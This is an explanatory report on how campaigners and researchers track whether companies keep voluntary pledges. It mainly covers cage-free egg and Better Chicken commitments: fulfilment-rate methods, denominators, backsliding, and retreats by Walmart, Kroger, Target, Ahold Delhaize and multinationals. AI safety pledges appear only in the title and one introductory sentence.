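# Tracking Whether Companies Keep Voluntary Pledges: Cage-Free Eggs, Deforestation and AI Safety

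## What a voluntary pledge is and how its keeping is measured

A voluntary pledge, or commitment, is a public promise by a company to do something the law doesn't require. Supermarkets and restaurant chains have promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Traders and manufacturers have promised to stop buying goods grown on cleared forest, and AI companies have promised to test their most capable models for severe risks and act on the results. Campaign groups, researchers and journalists check whether companies keep these promises. Their findings depend a good deal on how they interpret a promise and what they count.

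### The parts of a pledge

In a press release of 5 April, the American retailer Walmart (2016) announced the goal of "a 100 percent cage-free egg supply chain by 2025". The pledge covered Walmart U.S. and the warehouse chain Sam's Club U.S., but not Walmart's shops abroad. Fortune (2016) reported that Walmart also meant to require nests, perches and at least one square foot of space per hen. The pledge set no interim targets between 2016 and 2025.

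It is harder to tell which eggs the promise covered. An "egg supply chain" could include the liquid egg in a cake mix as well as the eggs in a carton. Some other companies specify this in their pledges ("shell, liquid, ingredients"). Walmart's release did not, and the company's current page on the subject, *Animal Welfare*, applies the 2025 target only to shell eggs. The cage-free share also depends on which shell eggs are counted. For its 2026 financial year, Walmart reports 30.4% at Walmart U.S., 67.0% at Sam's Club, and 100% for Sam's Club's own brand.

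The measured share also depends on the unit. In *Access to Safer, Healthier Food and Products*, Walmart reports the cage-free share of its net sales of shell eggs, based on suppliers' reports. Because cage-free eggs usually cost more, their share of sales revenue is usually higher than their share of eggs sold. Bollard and Buckland (2025), in *Crunch time for cage-free*, found that the cheapest dozen at a Target store in Chicago was $4.69 for cage-free eggs and $2.99 for caged ones. At those prices, a shop that sold 20 dozen cage-free eggs and 80 dozen caged eggs would be 20% cage-free by number of eggs and 28% by revenue.

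The outside checks mentioned in Walmart's 2016 release were for a promise separate from its cage-free pledge. Walmart said third parties would monitor every year whether its shell egg suppliers met the guidelines of United Egg Producers, an industry body, or an equivalent standard. Those guidelines allow cages. Walmart now reports that all its shell egg suppliers comply with its general welfare standards, even though most of the shell eggs at Walmart U.S. in the same year came from caged hens. A reader who saw "third party" and "100 percent" in the release could easily have mistaken which promise they referred to.

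The last element is the escape clause, wording that lets a company miss a pledge without breaking it. The release tied the goal to "available supply, affordability and customer demand", and the policy on Walmart's website also made it subject to regulatory changes. Walmart attached no numbers to these conditions, such as a price above which cage-free eggs would be unaffordable or a level of demand that would oblige it to go ahead. When it backed away, it said that customers and suppliers had "not kept pace", as Bollard and Buckland quote it, meaning that its conditions on demand and supply had not been met. It now calls the goal an "aspiration" that "was not achieved".

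Walmart has a defence against the charge that it broke its pledge if the pledge is read literally, but a retailer partly controls the conditions it cites. Bollard and Buckland, who write for Open Philanthropy, a funder of farm-animal campaigns, make this point about Kroger, another supermarket chain that cited weak demand. They say Kroger could stop stocking caged eggs, and has done so in the seven states that require it. A tracker has to decide how to treat such conditions before the deadline, because afterwards any choice will seem to favour one side.

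### Why companies pledge and why outsiders check

CBS News reported at the time that animal-welfare groups had lobbied Walmart to make its pledge. Such campaigns are the best-documented reason food companies make pledges about hens. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a review of the evidence for animal advocates, cites a 2018 study by Founders Pledge, which advises donors on charities. The study found that many large companies announced cage-free pledges right after a campaign had targeted them, some in joint press releases with the campaigners. Companies also cite their customers' expectations, as Walmart did in its press release.

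A company may also hope that a pledge will keep lawmakers from writing a rule. This motive is plausible but hard to document, since companies have little reason to admit it. There is better evidence for the weaker claim that companies prepare for a coming law, which is different from trying to prevent one. Forest 500's *Data shows regulation drives action* (2026), a yearly assessment of 500 companies with great influence on deforestation, found that 68 of them cited a coming European Union deforestation law in their public documents.

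A company that makes a voluntary pledge also holds the evidence of whether it kept it. No regulator asks for that evidence, and a shopper cannot tell from a cake whether its eggs were cage-free. Customers could punish a broken pledge, but someone would have to tell them about it, and the company has no reason to. In one survey that Faunalytics cites, 46% of a large American grocery chain's customers said they would definitely or probably shop elsewhere if the store broke a cage-free pledge. But people overstate such intentions, and in another survey 56% of egg buyers did not know whether their grocery store had made a pledge at all.

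### Registers and statuses

Outsiders usually begin with a register, which lists each pledge's wording, scope, deadline and current status. ChickenWatch, a register of promises about laying hens and chickens raised for meat, has a row for each pledge with its text, the countries and brands it covers, the deadline, a link to the company's own page and, in most cases, a link to a stored copy. Walmart's pledge for Brazil, due in 2028, is listed separately from its American one. The column for the date of the promise is headed "Victory date", which reflects the register's ties to campaigning. The people who keep the list often campaigned for the pledges on it, so they know the pledges well but also have a stake in the campaigns looking successful.

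The Open Wing Alliance's *Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Report* (2022) sorts the pledges in this register into three categories. The alliance, a coalition of groups that campaign against cages, calls a pledge "fulfilled" when the company has completed it, "reporting" when the company has partly fulfilled it, and "not reporting" when there is no public report on it. The "reporting" category includes both companies at 5% and companies at 95%.

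According to Faunalytics, advocates consider a cage-free pledge fulfilled once the company publicly announces that all its eggs now come from cage-free farms. Such an announcement is a self-report, a company's own statement that it has kept a pledge or made progress on it. Verification means checking that statement against evidence the company does not control. Faunalytics reports that advocacy groups confirm fulfilment by reading the company's website and reports, asking a supplier, or relying on a third-party audit. Reading the company's website confirms only that the company made the claim. A supplier's confirmation is better evidence, but the supplier has an interest in keeping the company as a customer.

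Some trackers give companies a disclosure score, a grade based only on what they publish, so anything a company doesn't report counts as a failure. Forest 500 uses this approach, giving a quarter of the score for setting commitments and the rest for implementing them, reporting on them and having them verified. The method treats all 500 companies alike and doesn't need their cooperation. However, a company that does the right thing without reporting it scores badly, and a false claim can earn points unless the scorer marks down unverified claims.

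### What goes into the denominator

The fulfilment rate is the number of pledges a tracker counts as kept, divided by the number that have fallen due. In an invented example, ten companies pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. Nine are small companies that each buy 1 million eggs a year and keep the pledge. The tenth buys 91 million a year and does not keep it. The table gives four legitimate calculations a tracker could make from these numbers.

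| What the tracker counts | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that kept the pledge | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Eggs that those companies buy | 9 million of 100 million | 9% |
| All cage-free eggs, if the large buyer has switched 30% of its purchases | 36.3 million of 100 million | 36% |
| Companies, if the large buyer deletes its pledge and the tracker drops it from the list | 9 of 9 | 100% |

The share of companies that keep their cage-free pledges is close to meaningless as a measure of how many hens benefit. A reader raised this objection in a comment on Betts (2025), which announced the Open Wing Alliance's latest results, and asked for a rate by hens or eggs. If the companies that use more eggs keep fewer of their pledges, a count of pledges overstates progress. A rate by hens or eggs is hard to calculate because a company that publishes the cage-free share of its eggs need not publish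 how many it buys.

Pledges in real registers vary widely in weight. ChickenWatch has one row for Arcos Dorados's promise covering McDonald's in 20 countries and territories, and one row for a single restaurant in Finland. It has two rows for what looks like a single promise about chicken meat by the French retail group Les Mousquetaires, one for each of two supermarket brands, with the same wording and source document. If the group keeps that promise, a simple count will record two successes.

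A deadline cohort is the set of pledges that fall due in the same year. Published rates often pool several cohorts, which can hide a bad year. If companies have kept 90% of 900 older pledges and 40% of 100 new ones, the pooled rate is still 85%. Some pledges don't fit neatly into one cohort because they have more than one deadline. Carrefour promised cage-free shell eggs in Argentina by 2025 for its own brands and by 2028 for all brands. ChickenWatch files the whole promise under 2028, so a failure to meet the 2025 deadline would not show up in the 2025 figures.

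The date of the count also matters. Sarfas (2025), in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, wrote that the vast majority of companies with 2024 deadlines had kept their pledges on time. The 92% figure cannot show this, because it combines 2024 with all earlier years and dates from July 2025, which gave companies about seven extra months to finish. The alliance made its previous count in April, which gave late companies only four extra months. The same reader who asked Betts about hens suggested counting at the end of each deadline year. Betts replied that workload had delayed the report, and that an April count would also have shown a rise.

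### Forms of backsliding

Backsliding is any weakening of a pledge. A company can:

- miss the deadline
- postpone it
- narrow the promise to fewer products, brands or countries
- soften the wording, for instance from "goal" to "aspiration"
- stop reporting on it
- delete it

Forest 500 also counts withdrawal from a third-party certification scheme, which removes the check even where the promise stays in place.

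Outsiders notice some of these much more easily than others. A shortfall is easy to spot when the company publishes figures that show it. But if a company changes a date on a web page, someone who sees only the new page can't tell, so a register needs stored copies of the original wording. Bollard and Buckland describe companies that still publish their cage-free share but have quietly removed the promise to reach 100%, and others that still insist they will meet the deadline but have published no figures for years. The first group no longer has a target to miss, and outsiders can't tell whether the second group has missed its target.

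### Three questions behind one percentage

Readers tend to want a fulfilment rate to show whether companies did what they said, whether the practice changed, and whether the pledges caused the change. For Walmart, the answers differ. It did not reach 100%, but the cage-free share of shell egg sales at Walmart U.S. rose from 20% in its 2022 financial year to 30.4% in 2026. It is doubtful that the pledge had much to do with the rise. Bollard and Buckland, who are sympathetic to cage-free pledges, concede that the progress of Walmart and other laggards may be due mainly to laws that stop them selling caged eggs in seven states.

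Conversely, a company can keep a pledge without changing anything. ChickenWatch lists McDonald's in France as cage-free "since 2019", with 2019 as both the date of the pledge and its deadline. The entry counts as a success whether the company had worked towards the change for years and announced it at the end, or campaigners had prompted it to act quickly.

Counting kept promises doesn't show whether the pledges caused the change, because it doesn't show what would have happened without them. Faunalytics acknowledges this. The European Union banned the older type of battery cage from 2012, and ten American states have banned such cages or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens, so companies in those places might have switched anyway. Faunalytics cites a study of 44 countries over 13 years that accounts for legislation. In that study, each additional cage-free pledge was associated with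 a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens living outside cages. This is better evidence of the pledges' effect than any fulfilment rate, though growing public dislike of cages could have led to both the pledges and the move away from cages.

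## Cage-free egg pledges: who counts them and what the counts show

Three trackers follow cage-free egg pledges: ChickenWatch, EggTrack and the Open Wing Alliance's yearly fulfilment report. Animal-welfare groups run all three and use each other's data, so a company listed as a success in all three may not have passed three separate checks.

### How the trackers work

ChickenWatch is the broadest of these trackers. Anyone can suggest a correction by commenting on its spreadsheet, and a form takes new pledges and progress reports. Beside each pledge's status are two columns for evidence of progress, one for a document or screenshot and one for a link, but they are often empty even for pledges marked as fulfilled. Of the five cage-free pledges marked as fulfilled in the spreadsheet's opening rows, only one, by McDonald's in France, has anything in these columns. The other four each link to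 a page about the policy, which may contain the company's announcement.

The register has one deadline column and no status for withdrawn pledges. If its keepers overwrite the old date when a company postpones, the pledge is no longer counted with those due on the original date, and the fulfilment rate for that group goes up.

EggTrack, run by the charity Compassion in World Farming (CIWF), covers fewer companies in more detail. CIWF chooses among companies with dated pledges based on their revenue, egg use and market influence. It asks each one what percentage of its eggs is cage-free, but includes only figures the company has published. EggTrack can therefore show that a company has reached 60% cage-free, while ChickenWatch would list it only as "Reporting".

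EggTrack can't show whether a company that has published nothing has made any progress. In 2018, only 27 of the 100 American companies it tracked had published a figure. When Bloomberg asked some of the others, Disney said its parks, resorts and cruise line already used cage-free eggs, and Mars said it was more than 40% cage-free. Walmart declined to comment.

The alliance's yearly report summarizes ChickenWatch's data, and ChickenWatch sometimes relies on EggTrack, which takes its figures from what companies publish. For example, ChickenWatch's evidence for McDonald's in France is a 2019 EggTrack report. Campaign groups also accept supplier confirmations and third-party audits as proof, but ChickenWatch has no column for the kind of proof, so a reader can't find out how many of the fulfilled pledges anyone has audited.

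The meaning of "100% cage-free" is also becoming less clear. The alliance counts Lagardère Travel Retail, which runs shops in airports and railway stations, as fully cage-free worldwide. In Asia, according to an announcement carried by KOTA Radio, the company reached 100% with 62% cage-free eggs and 38% credits. A company that buys credits pays for cage-free production elsewhere and keeps buying ordinary eggs for its own use. The hens may benefit just as much, and Lagardère disclosed the split, but some of its customers in Asia may still be eating eggs from caged hens.

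### The counters are also the campaigners

ChickenWatch records whether each pledge came from a "Campaign" or "Dialogue", and the groups that keep the count also ran many of the campaigns. *Fair and Fowl* (Sarfas, 2025) describes a separate yearly ranking in which the Open Wing Alliance sorts companies into "Early Birds" and "Bad Eggs". Campaigners use the ranking to pressure the companies at the bottom. The Humane League, the American charity behind the alliance, reports that the food retailer REWE reinstated its cage-free pledge eleven days after the ranking named it, and that REWE also published a figure of 83% progress. Advocates had already been pressing REWE for months, so the ranking may not be the only cause, but the timing suggests that it helped.

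Campaigners have reasons to want both high and low fulfilment rates. They need failures to campaign against, but they also need to show donors that pledges work and persuade reluctant companies that everyone else is going cage-free, and a rate of 92% helps with both. Faunalytics advises advocates to stress, when they first approach a company, that its competitors are already making commitments.

There is no sign that the alliance invents its figures, but its publicity sometimes exaggerates them. In October 2025, The Humane League's press release *The Open Wing Alliance Releases Fair And Fowl 2025 Report* (2025) announced that a majority of global companies had reached their "2025 Cage-Free Goals". More than two months of the year remained, and the 92% rate the alliance was then publicising covered only deadlines up to 2024. The best safeguard against such exaggeration is that the register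 is public, so other people can make their own calculations. Faunalytics did so in early 2026 and got a much lower figure.

### From 92% to 64%

For years, the reported share of cage-free egg pledges that companies kept was high and rising. It was 85% for pledges due in 2020, according to The Poultry Site's *New report shows that 85% of corporate cage-free egg commitments have been met* (2021). By July 2025, companies had kept 92% of the pledges due by the end of 2024, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*, which reports that the count covered 1,147 companies. The figures for the years in between come from Food Processing, the Open Wing Alliance (2023) and The Humane League.

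| Count made in | Deadlines covered | Rate | Size given with the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | up to 2020 | 85% | 954 pledges due |
| 2022 | up to 2021 | 88% | none for all sectors together |
| 2023 | up to 2022 | 89% | 1,157 companies finished |
| 2024 | up to 2023 | 89% | 1,201 pledges kept |
| July 2025 | up to 2024 | 92% | 1,147 companies covered |
| February 2026 | up to 2025 | 64% | over 1,000 pledges due in 2025 alone |

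Faunalytics calculated the last row from ChickenWatch's data, dated 2 February 2026 in a post sharing it. In the same data, companies had kept 93% of the pledges due before 2025. The whole fall therefore comes from the pledges due in 2025, which make up about 40% of all cage-free pledges.

Nobody seems to have published a rate for pledges due in 2025 alone, but we can infer one. If 1,147 pledges fell due by the end of 2024 and another 1,000 in 2025, companies had kept 64% of 2,147 pledges, or about 1,374. The older pledges account for 93% of 1,147, or about 1,067. That leaves about 307 kept pledges out of the 1,000 due in 2025, a rate of about 31%.

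This is an inference, and the size of the older group is uncertain. If the 1,201 pledges kept by 2024 were 89% of those due, about 1,350 were due by then. Yet a year later the alliance gave its total as 1,147, and a cumulative total should not shrink. Most likely, one figure counts pledges and the other counts companies, some of which have several pledges, but the people who maintain the count may also have merged or removed entries. The rate for 2025 is about 25% if there were 1,350 older pledges, and 34% if there were 1,147 and "over 1,000" due in 2025 means 1,100. These estimates suggest that companies had kept roughly a quarter to a third of the pledges due in 2025.

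The calculation also assumes that the 64% is cumulative, which is the more likely reading. Faunalytics applies the figure to pledges "with a deadline of 2025 or earlier" and uses "or earlier" for its regional rates too, and the alliance's own series is cumulative. But Faunalytics also mentions a lower rate for companies that "set a 2025 deadline", which could mean that the 64% covers only those companies. In that case, the 2025 rate would be 64% and the cumulative rate would be close to 80%.

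The February count also came early, about a month after the deadline and before many companies had published their figures for 2025. The July 2025 count, by contrast, came seven months after the 2024 deadlines. Rates for older cohorts have kept rising after their first count. The rate for pledges due by 2023, for example, rose from 89% to 93%. The 2025 cohort's rate will probably rise too, but about 600 more companies would have to report that they had finished for the cumulative rate to return to 92%.

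The 2025 pledges did so much worse probably in part because companies choose their own deadlines, and those that had finished or nearly finished chose early ones. Many early pledges were also European, and the European Union's cage ban was already in force. In EggTrack's European report for 2018, companies had reported success on 74 of the 76 pledges that had fallen due. By contrast, 2025 was a round number that campaigners and companies settled on. Faunalytics notes that many companies set their deadlines under campaign pressure or copied a benchmark date, without working out how long the change would take.

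The time allowed was not obviously too short. According to a Humane League report cited by Faunalytics, leading American restaurants and convenience stores took an average of 6.57 years to keep their cage-free pledges, and a company that pledged in 2016 had nine years to do so. But that average leaves out the companies that never finished.

Most of the unkept pledges may also come from companies that have not reported their progress. The opening rows of ChickenWatch list 21 cage-free pledges due in 2025. None is marked fulfilled, and 16 are marked "Not Reporting". Of those 16, 14 cover Brazil or Mexico, and many come from bakeries, cafés and restaurants that may not publish any reports. These rows are not a random sample, and statuses change as reports come in. But they suggest that some of the pledges not counted as fulfilled belong to small firms that have not reported, rather than to large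 companies that have announced they are giving up.

In August 2025 Sarfas wrote that the next fulfilment report would show which companies were "truly honoring their word". The alliance does not appear to have published that report by early December 2026. BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (2026), a May article on foodservice pledges, still gave the older 92% rate for deadlines up to 2024. The Humane League's petition *Tell Corporate Execs* claims that most global food brands have got rid of cages or are "actively meeting their targets". That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2025 cohort unless "actively meeting" includes companies that have missed their deadline.

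### Counting hens

In all these rates, a small café counts as much as a supermarket chain. Betts did not answer the reader's request for a rate weighted by hens or eggs, and nobody could calculate one from ChickenWatch, which has no column for the number of eggs a company buys. The alliance does estimate the number of hens affected for some companies. Sarfas says 85 global companies reported progress in 2024, affecting an estimated 3.3 million hens, or about 39,000 per company.

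In the United States, government data provide another check. The Department of Agriculture started a monthly report on cage-free egg production when companies began making cage-free pledges in large numbers. According to The Humane League, it did this by adding questions to its existing surveys of egg producers. The producers are still reporting on their own barns, but the figures don't come from the companies that made the pledges or the campaigners who count them.

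The share of American hens living outside cages rose from 6% in 2015 to 45.7% in mid-2025, and BriefGlance gives 48% for May 2026. The share would have to be much higher for companies to keep all their pledges. A 2019 estimate put the required share at 72%, or about 223 million hens, and a researcher cited by Faunalytics put it at 75%.

These figures set an upper limit on how far companies have kept their American pledges by volume. If every cage-free egg in the country went to a company with a pledge, those companies would have 61% of the eggs they promised to buy, given that 45.7% of hens are cage-free and 75% would need to be. The more favourable figures, 48% and 72%, give 67%. The true share must be lower, because shops that never made a pledge also sell cage-free eggs, either to comply with state laws or because some shoppers choose them. The estimates of what companies need are rough,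 since many don't publish how many eggs they buy, but even the higher limit is far below 92%.

The cage-free share of the flock rose by 40 percentage points in ten years, a very large change in how a country keeps its hens, so the counts do not show a failure. The flock data also reflect partial progress, which the fulfilment rate leaves out. A chain that moves from 10% to 90% cage-free has changed the lives of many hens but still counts as not having kept its pledge.

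A lack of cage-free eggs doesn't seem to explain the shortfall very well either. Faunalytics cites a survey of 37 American egg producers in which 49% expected ample supply in 2025 and 2026, and 46% expected brief shortages. None expected cage-free eggs to run short relative to high demand. Producers have an interest in reassuring their customers, but they also lose money if they build cage-free barns and nobody buys the eggs.

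In Asia, the gap between pledges kept and market share is even wider. Companies there had kept 58% of the pledges due by 2025, according to Faunalytics. Yet *Cage-Free Egg Market Prevalence In Japan And Future Strategy* (Uehara-Cavalier, 2026) found that cage-free eggs have only 1.12% of the Japanese market, even though sales in Greater Tokyo have roughly doubled in four years. Both figures can be right, because Japan is only one country and a hotel or small food manufacturer can keep its pledge while nearly everyone else still buys eggs from caged hens. *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China* (Mukha, 2026) reports that most of the businesses in China that promised cage-free eggs by 2025 have not kept that promise.

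Some multinational companies publish figures by region, which can reveal large differences that a worldwide average would hide. *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaign press release on LiveNews.co.nz, gives figures for several companies that had pledged to go cage-free worldwide by 2025. The hotel group IHG reports that 99.2% of its hotels in the United States were in line with its pledge in 2025, compared with 0% in Greater China. At the hotels Marriott manages, cage-free eggs made up 90.84% of spending on eggs in the United States and 59.13% in Greater China.

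### Whether the pledges caused the change

Neither the fulfilment rate nor the flock data show how much of the change would have happened without pledges. The best attempt to find out is the 44-country study, *The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards*. Because it covers many countries over 13 years, it can relate the growth of cage-free housing to the number of new pledges. The average increase reported by Faunalytics, 0.035 percentage points per pledge, accounts for cage-free laws, the most obvious alternative explanation.

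The study relates hen housing to the number of pledges made, whether or not companies kept them. Because it uses data on how hens are housed, it doesn't depend on companies' reports of their own progress. On average, 100 more pledges go with an increase of 3.5 percentage points in the share of hens housed cage-free.

That average fits individual countries badly. By early 2019, campaigners had won pledges from a little over 200 American companies. At 0.035 points each, 200 pledges would correspond to a rise of 7 points, but the actual rise in the United States between 2015 and 2025 was about 40. The two figures don't contradict each other, because American chains are unusually large and several states passed laws. But we can infer little about a particular pledge from an average over thousands of very different ones.

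Faunalytics overstates the result when it calls the study clear evidence that pledges "are driving real change", because the study shows only an association. Companies may be more willing to make a pledge where cage-free eggs are already becoming cheaper and easier to buy, so growth in cage-free farming could lead to pledges as well as result from them. Campaign groups also tend to lobby for laws, publish undercover investigations and approach companies in the same country at the same time. Any of these could influence egg producers, and adjusting for laws accounts for only the first.

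Better evidence would require better records, such as the shared database Faunalytics suggests. It would list which companies campaigners approached, when, and with what tactics, along with the dates of the pledges. Researchers could then compare companies targeted early with similar ones targeted later or not at all.

### The Better Chicken Commitment

The same campaign groups have asked companies for a harder promise about chickens raised for meat. The Better Chicken Commitment, which dates from 2016, requires more space for each bird, better-equipped housing, more humane slaughter, slower-growing breeds, and a third-party check of compliance. European companies usually sign a regional version, the European Chicken Commitment.

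Companies have mostly not kept their pledges. According to Faunalytics, they had fulfilled 6% of the pledges due by 2025 as of February 2026, with a rate of 35% in Europe and 1% in North America. Of the companies that made these pledges, 76% had not publicly reported any progress.

ChickenWatch lists two pledges by the American restaurant chain Just Salad, one on eggs and one on chicken meat, both dated 9 December 2019 and due in 2024. The chain has been cage-free since 2021, but its status on chicken meat is "Not Reporting".

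Cost explains much of the difference. A cage-free pledge requires one change, while the Better Chicken Commitment requires several. Producers resist the switch to slower-growing breeds most, because those birds cost more to raise. Meeting all the requirements adds between 6% and 22% to the cost of producing a chicken, according to figures Faunalytics cites. The standards of proof also differ. A company's own announcement is enough for a cage-free pledge to count as fulfilled, but the Better Chicken Commitment requires outside verification. Some of the gap between 64% and 6% may therefore exist because it is easier to claim success on a cage-free pledge.

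A rate that counts only complete success also misses partial progress here. CIWF runs a second tracker, ChickenTrack, which records a percentage for each requirement. *ChickenTrack 2023* (CIWF, 2023) sets out its rules, which follow the commitment's requirement that companies publish their progress on every requirement each year. CIWF (2025) reports that in one year, the share of chicken at the British bakery chain Greggs that met the natural light requirement rose from 16% to 78%, and the share that met the space requirement rose from 49% to 65%, but ChickenWatch would list Greggs as "Reporting" in both years.

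ChickenTrack also shows where companies are making little progress. CIWF singled out six companies for passing 30% on breed, among them Marks & Spencer and Carrefour's French and Polish businesses. It also found many companies falling behind, some below 20% on key requirements. More than 350 of these pledges fall due in 2026, the most common deadline. The Humane League UK reports that several large British hospitality companies have signalled a move away from the commitment.

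### The forecasts of 2019

By early 2019, two organisations that advise donors on charities had estimated how likely companies were to keep these pledges. Founders Pledge put the probability at 60% for cage-free pledges and 30% for pledges about chickens raised for meat. Animal Charity Evaluators used a range of 31% to 86% for welfare pledges of any type, with an average of about 53%. Both relied on judgement, because few of the pledges had fallen due.

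For several years the forecasts looked too pessimistic. The 92% rate of July 2025 was above the top of Animal Charity Evaluators' range. The 64% rate of February 2026 is within that range and close to what Founders Pledge expected for eggs. Founders Pledge's forecast for chicken meat has so far been too optimistic.

The forecasts for eggs matched the counts partly by luck. They set no deadline for companies, so a supermarket that goes cage-free in 2029 would count as a success in Founders Pledge's forecast and as a failure in a count of pledges kept by 2025. Both organisations also made their forecasts to estimate how much good a donation would do, which depends more on the number of animals affected than on the number of companies. For American hens, the ceiling is 61% to 67%, so the 60% forecast could be about right or too high. The forecasters did correctly expect that the early successes,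 almost complete in Europe by 2018, were a poor guide to the remaining pledges.

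## How companies backed out of cage-free pledges around the 2025 deadline

Supermarkets sell more than half of the eggs in the United States, and most of the large chains missed their 2025 deadlines. In Vox's *The real reason all of your eggs still aren’t cage-free* (2026), Josh Balk calls the grocers the main reason roughly 48% of the country's egg supply is cage-free rather than 80%. Balk runs the Accountability Board, a group that presses food companies to keep their animal welfare promises. Hotel groups, caterers and food manufacturers also retreated from their pledges, several by excluding Asia.

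### Lower targets and later dates

Walmart published its cage-free share every year, so the public could see in advance that it would miss its 2025 goal. In May 2023 its website still listed the goal, beside Walmart U.S. shares of 18%, 20% and 21% for three successive years. At that pace it would have needed about 50 more years to reach 100%. The company had already conceded that it would probably miss the goal, as WATTAgNet's *Walmart, Kroger will not meet 2025 cage-free commitments* reported, and it set no new date.

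Kroger both delayed its deadline and lowered its target. In 2016 it promised a fully cage-free egg supply by 2025 because its customers were "moving to cage-free at an increasing rate", according to Consumerist's *Another Day, Another Company Switching To Cage-Free Eggs* (2016). In its *Laying Hen Welfare Update* (2022), Kroger replaced this pledge with a target of 70% by 2030 and put off deciding whether 100% was feasible. It described the change as "extending our cage-free egg roadmap". A tracker that recorded only deadlines would show the five-year delay but not the cut from 100% to 70%.

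In December 2024, Ahold Delhaize, the Dutch owner of Food Lion and Stop & Shop, moved its American cage-free deadline from 2025 to 2032. In mid-2025, Ahold Delhaize USA announced that more than 65% of its egg "assortment" was cage-free. That figure makes progress look greater because it counts the different egg products on the shelf, so an expensive carton that few people buy counts as much as the cheapest caged dozen. Ahold Delhaize USA's *Advancing Animal Welfare* (2026) gives both measures. Cage-free eggs made up 65% of its egg products in 2025 but 29% of its unit sales.

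Ahold Delhaize's new cage-free milestones use two measures that are easy to confuse: share of products and share of unit sales. Sustainable Food Business' *Ahold Delhaize publishes cage-free timeline across US operations following activist pressure* gives the product targets as 75% cage-free by 2026 and 90% by 2030. The corresponding targets for unit sales are 35% and 70%.

In 2022, Target had yearly milestones for cage-free eggs, including 75–80% by the end of that year and 100% by the end of 2025, according to WATTAgNet's *Target announces plans for 100% cage-free egg sourcing*. In July 2024, it disclosed on the last page of its sustainability report that it would miss the 2025 goal, the Minnesota Star Tribune reported. Target now promises 100% by 2030, with 57–61% of unit sales by the end of 2026. Its reported share at the end of 2021 was 57%. If that figure measured revenue rather than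 unit sales, Target has made more progress than the comparison suggests, because cage-free eggs cost more. Even so, its 2026 milestone is well below the 75–80% it had planned for 2022.

The caterer Sodexo postponed only part of its pledge. It extended its timeline to as late as 2035 in countries where cage-free supply chains are still developing, according to the campaigners' release carried by LiveNews.co.nz.

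### Narrower promises, silence and deleted targets

The same release covers ten multinationals that had each promised to go cage-free worldwide by 2025. Unilever reports that 100% of its eggs in Europe and North America are cage-free, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania, from 2023, is 7%. It says it will end its worldwide commitment. In September 2026 Kraft Heinz issued a policy that promises cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe. Elsewhere, the company says it will "continue to monitor the availability and affordability of cage-free eggs". Because the campaigners had the original pledges and their dates, they could show that the promise had shrunk.

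Regional figures show this kind of retreat best. IHG's cage-free pledge covered its "entire global estate", and the company now gives no target date. It counts 99.2% of its hotels in the United States as in line with the pledge, 79.9% in Europe, 8.9% in East Asia and the Pacific, and none in Greater China. Even the high figures need careful interpretation, because IHG includes hotels that serve no eggs and hotels in places with cage-free laws. Grupo Bimbo, a Mexican bakery company, publishes one combined figure of 57% for Europe, Asia and Africa, so outsiders can't work out its Asian share.

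In June 2025, Bollard and Buckland found that Subway still insisted it would be fully cage-free by the end of the year but had published no update on its progress for years. The hotel chain Best Western had done the same. Silence is hard to report as news because nothing happens on any particular day. Someone has to keep asking, and even that may yield little. When Vox asked the large grocers about their progress, only two answered. Target pointed to a report that didn't address the questions, and Meijer said that more than half of its eggs were cage-free but gave no exact percentage.

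According to Bollard and Buckland, Albertsons and Marriott published their progress but quietly removed the promise to reach 100% cage-free. By March 2026, however, Vox was listing Albertsons among the chains that don't publish their progress. Either Albertsons had since stopped reporting or one of the two accounts is wrong.

Other companies removed their pledges and published no figures. The Humane League lists HP Hood, Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods in this group, according to *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026). In Britain, the supermarket chain Iceland Foods dropped its pledge, according to the trade outlet aviNews.

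Marriott and Burger King had both set earlier deadlines for going cage-free. In 2013 Marriott promised to be cage-free by 2015, and it missed that date with little comment. In 2018, after a single day of campaigning against it, it promised 2025 instead. Burger King pledged in 2012 to go cage-free by 2017 and later moved the date to 2025.

The evidence for these retreats is uneven. Walmart, Kroger, Target and Ahold Delhaize describe theirs on their own websites. Campaigners report those of Unilever, Kraft Heinz, Sodexo and IHG, citing the companies' documents. The claims about Subway come from people who fund campaigns against such companies, though Subway could easily rebut them by publishing its cage-free figures.

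### Demand, price and supply

Most companies blamed weak demand, high prices or short supply. In the United States, weak demand is the most plausible explanation. Around the time of the 2016 pledges, bird flu had made ordinary eggs so expensive that cage-free ones cost little more, and many shoppers switched. When ordinary eggs became cheap again, many switched back. Kroger could therefore have been right both in 2016, when it said customers were moving to cage-free eggs, and in 2022, when it complained that they weren't buying enough of them.

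But Kroger had promised to change what it sold, whatever its customers preferred. Bollard and Buckland add that supermarkets don't label caged eggs as caged, so sales mainly show that people want cheap eggs. A chain that stops selling the cheapest eggs does risk losing customers to competitors that still sell them. Costco and Trader Joe's took that risk and have mostly kept their pledges, though their customers may care less about the price of eggs than Walmart's do.

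States that ban the sale of caged eggs provide a test of the price argument. At the Chicago Target mentioned earlier, the cheapest cage-free dozen cost $1.70 more than the cheapest caged dozen. In neighbouring Michigan, which has such a ban, Target sold a cage-free dozen for $2.99, the same price as the caged dozen in Chicago. Bollard and Buckland estimate that cage-free eggs cost 19 cents a dozen more to produce, about a ninth of the Chicago gap. They conclude that shops probably take a bigger margin on cage-free eggs because some customers will pay it.

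This is a spot check of shelf prices in June 2025, and a shop might sell eggs cheaply in one state and make up the money on other goods. But Bollard and Buckland report the same pattern at every other chain they checked. Where shops could sell both caged and cage-free eggs, the cage-free premium ran from $1 at Kroger to $2.50 at Publix. Nancy Barr, the head of Michigan's poultry industry body, also says egg costs there "have remained low" (quoted in The Humane League's *Did These Companies Keep Their Promises?*, 2026). She credits more than a decade of preparation, somewhat longer than the nine years that companies pledging in 2016 gave themselves.

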